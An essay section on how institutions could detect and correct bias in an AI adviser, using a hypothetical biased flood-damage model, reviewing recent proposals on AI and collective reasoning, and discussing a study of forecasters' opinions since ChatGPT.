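### An advisory body with one biased model

Suppose a national body uses one AI model to help decide which towns get flood defences. The model underestimates damage in rural districts by 15 percent, because it was trained mainly on insurance claims and rural households in this country buy less insurance. Nobody intended this, and each report looks reasonable.

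| Feature | How it could expose the bias | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Engineers compare predicted damage with real floods | Floods are rare and their damage varies widely |
| Outside community | A foreign agency or a rival model gives higher estimates | It relies on similar insurance claims |
| Refuge | A panel without AI surveys some of the same towns | A budget cut closes the panel |
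| Trained people | Staff work out a few estimates by hand | Everyone who knew how has retired |
| Intact records | Analysts change the share of insured homes in an old case and run it again | The supplier has withdrawn that version of the model |
| Shared control of appointments | A member chosen by rural councils asks why their towns rank low | The ministry chooses every member |
| Safety for dissenters | A junior engineer reports the pattern | She fears losing her job |

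These checks would work at different speeds. Suppose estimates for single towns typically miss the real damage by 60 percent in either direction. The random error in an average over *n* floods is then 60/√*n* percent. A bias of 15 percent stands out when it is twice this error, which takes 64 floods, or eight years if eight rural towns flood each year. If the panel's estimates typically differ from the model's by 30 percent, only 16 towns are needed, which the panel could survey in months. A difference would not show whether the panel or the model was right. If the panel had used the same insurance claims as the model, its agreement would make the error look better confirmed.

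Rerunning old cases would take an afternoon and point to the cause, but somebody would first have to suspect the insurance figures. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend keeping the records needed for such reruns, including the inputs, instructions and model version behind each decision. They explain that a bias like this is easy to miss because a chatbot gives its answers in private, so rivals can't object as they can when a newspaper slants a story.

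Nobody has measured the order in which an institution loses these protections, but we can guess it from what they cost and how long people work. Records would probably go first, as soon as the supplier replaced the model and nobody had kept the old version. The panel would go in a later budget cut, because it usually agrees with the model. Skilled staff would take a decade or two to retire. By then their successors, who had always used the model, would be choosing new staff and members, so control over appointments would narrow without anyone planning it. Dissenters could still speak, but they would have no other estimate to cite.

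The outside community would disappear once foreign agencies bought the same model, and the body could not prevent that. The independent test would last longest because floods would continue. But as with Soviet harvests, the test would do little good without independent people to check the results. The body should protect its records first, because it could lose them soonest and can keep them cheaply.

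### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Marchal and colleagues at Google want AI systems to earn trust as sources of knowledge through proven competence in each subject, honesty about uncertainty, and answers that others can check and, if wrong, refute. An AI would list its evidence and say when its conclusion would no longer hold. In the flood example, a note that the estimate assumed equal insurance everywhere would have revealed the problem, provided the model could identify that assumption. This condition is a serious limit, because models' explanations do not always match how they reached an answer. Marchal and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much. They argue for what to build but do not report a test of the whole system.

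Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to help people deliberate but leave the conclusions to them. Experiments support parts of this idea. In one study, an AI suggested more considerate wording during political arguments, which improved understanding without changing people's policy views. In another, an AI asked people to explain their reasons but added no arguments of its own, and their positions became less extreme. Whether that is an improvement depends on the position, since the abolition of slavery was once an extreme view.

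The same paper gives reasons to doubt that any facilitator can avoid steering. AI summaries tend to under-represent minority opinions, and the order in which a platform shows comments affects how fair people find the process. People also notice bias in an AI that disagrees with them but miss it in one that agrees, so participants' complaints would not reveal every problem. Enríquez and colleagues accept that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that such systems work reliably in general use.

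Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose monitoring institutions as well as models. A million polite, accurate comments could overwhelm a public consultation even if every one passed a safety test. They also propose simulating how institutions would cope and adopting rules that tighten as AI takes on more important work. Under such rules, a court that went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records and have a human approve each decision.

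Their most concrete evidence comes from Taiwan. In 2024, 447 randomly selected citizens met in 44 online groups to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed, and such advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. The case suggests that AI can help a public respond quickly to a visible problem, but it does not test whether monitoring would detect a subtle one. Simulations may not test this either, because simulated citizens built from language models inherit those models' biases.

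### Objections

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues for having many journalists, researchers and civic groups who challenge each other, even though a government might prefer one excellent AI fact-checker to avoid duplication. According to the paper, the designers of a single system would be reasoning in a circle. To know that it had correctly identified false claims, they would need to know that its method was reliable, and to know that, they would need to know which claims were false. An independent test, such as a resolved forecast, breaks the circle. On disputed questions without such a test, a central checker could spread its mistakes everywhere at once. The paper also notes that open debate can spread errors or help a majority defend them.

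Diversity can protect error too, as it did when Lysenko's followers kept their posts after 1965. Marchal and colleagues suggest a market in which people choose among AI systems with different approaches to knowledge, but many users might choose the most flattering one. It makes sense to protect people's freedom to pursue unpopular ideas without giving every idea equal weight in official decisions.

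Friction, meaning anything that deliberately slows access to an AI's answer, can make decisions less accurate today. If an AI decides 95 percent of cases correctly and an unaided panel 85 percent, sending the panel ten cases a year causes one extra mistake on average. Friction therefore causes few extra mistakes if only a sample of cases goes to the panel, but it would cause many more if everyone had to work without AI. A ministry could avoid the extra mistakes by having the panel decide the same cases in parallel and acting on the AI's answers, though panel members might take less care over decisions that had no effect.

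Competition makes these features hard to keep, even when they cost little. A ministry that keeps a panel working without AI looks wasteful beside one that doesn't, and a company whose AI challenges users may lose them to a rival whose AI agrees with them. Common purchasing rules could remove the disadvantage within one country, but not between countries. A comparison group in one country would also benefit everyone else who used the same model, so each country has a reason to let another pay for it. Archives and logs should survive competition best because they slow nobody down.

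Some people doubt that any of this needs planning, since societies adapted to the printing press and the internet without planning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that societies may have years instead of decades to adjust to AI, and that AI may weaken the institutions that would have to adjust. Their reply is plausible, but it rests more on argument than on measurement.

### Where history offers no precedent

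No historical community had to correct an adviser more capable than all its critics. Soviet geneticists understood heredity better than Lysenko did, and David Heron could follow the American eugenicists' reasoning well enough to find the flaw. Marchal and colleagues suggest that once AI surpasses human knowledge in a field, people should judge how it reasons, for instance whether its claims are consistent and testable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* adds that people can still notice when an AI is working outside its proper subject, and recommends that they regularly reconsider whether to defer to it. A patient can tell that a treatment is failing without understanding it, but people may not notice a gradual change in their own values, because they would judge the change by their new values.

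No adviser has been present in every country at once. The Catholic Church came closest in early modern Europe, but it did not control Protestant states. Spiro tested whether AI had already shifted expert opinion by examining 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Skilled forecasters had not detectably moved towards the models' answers, after allowing for movement towards the true outcome. However, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so ordinary users may be more easily influenced.

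Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, the forecasters' errors across five subjects already resembled the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned human biases from their training data. Five subjects are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, panels without AI and archives from before AI would share some of the models' errors. Archives would still matter if every living community had absorbed a newer mistake from AI, since they might be the only outside source left. They would help little with questions that arose after the archives ended.
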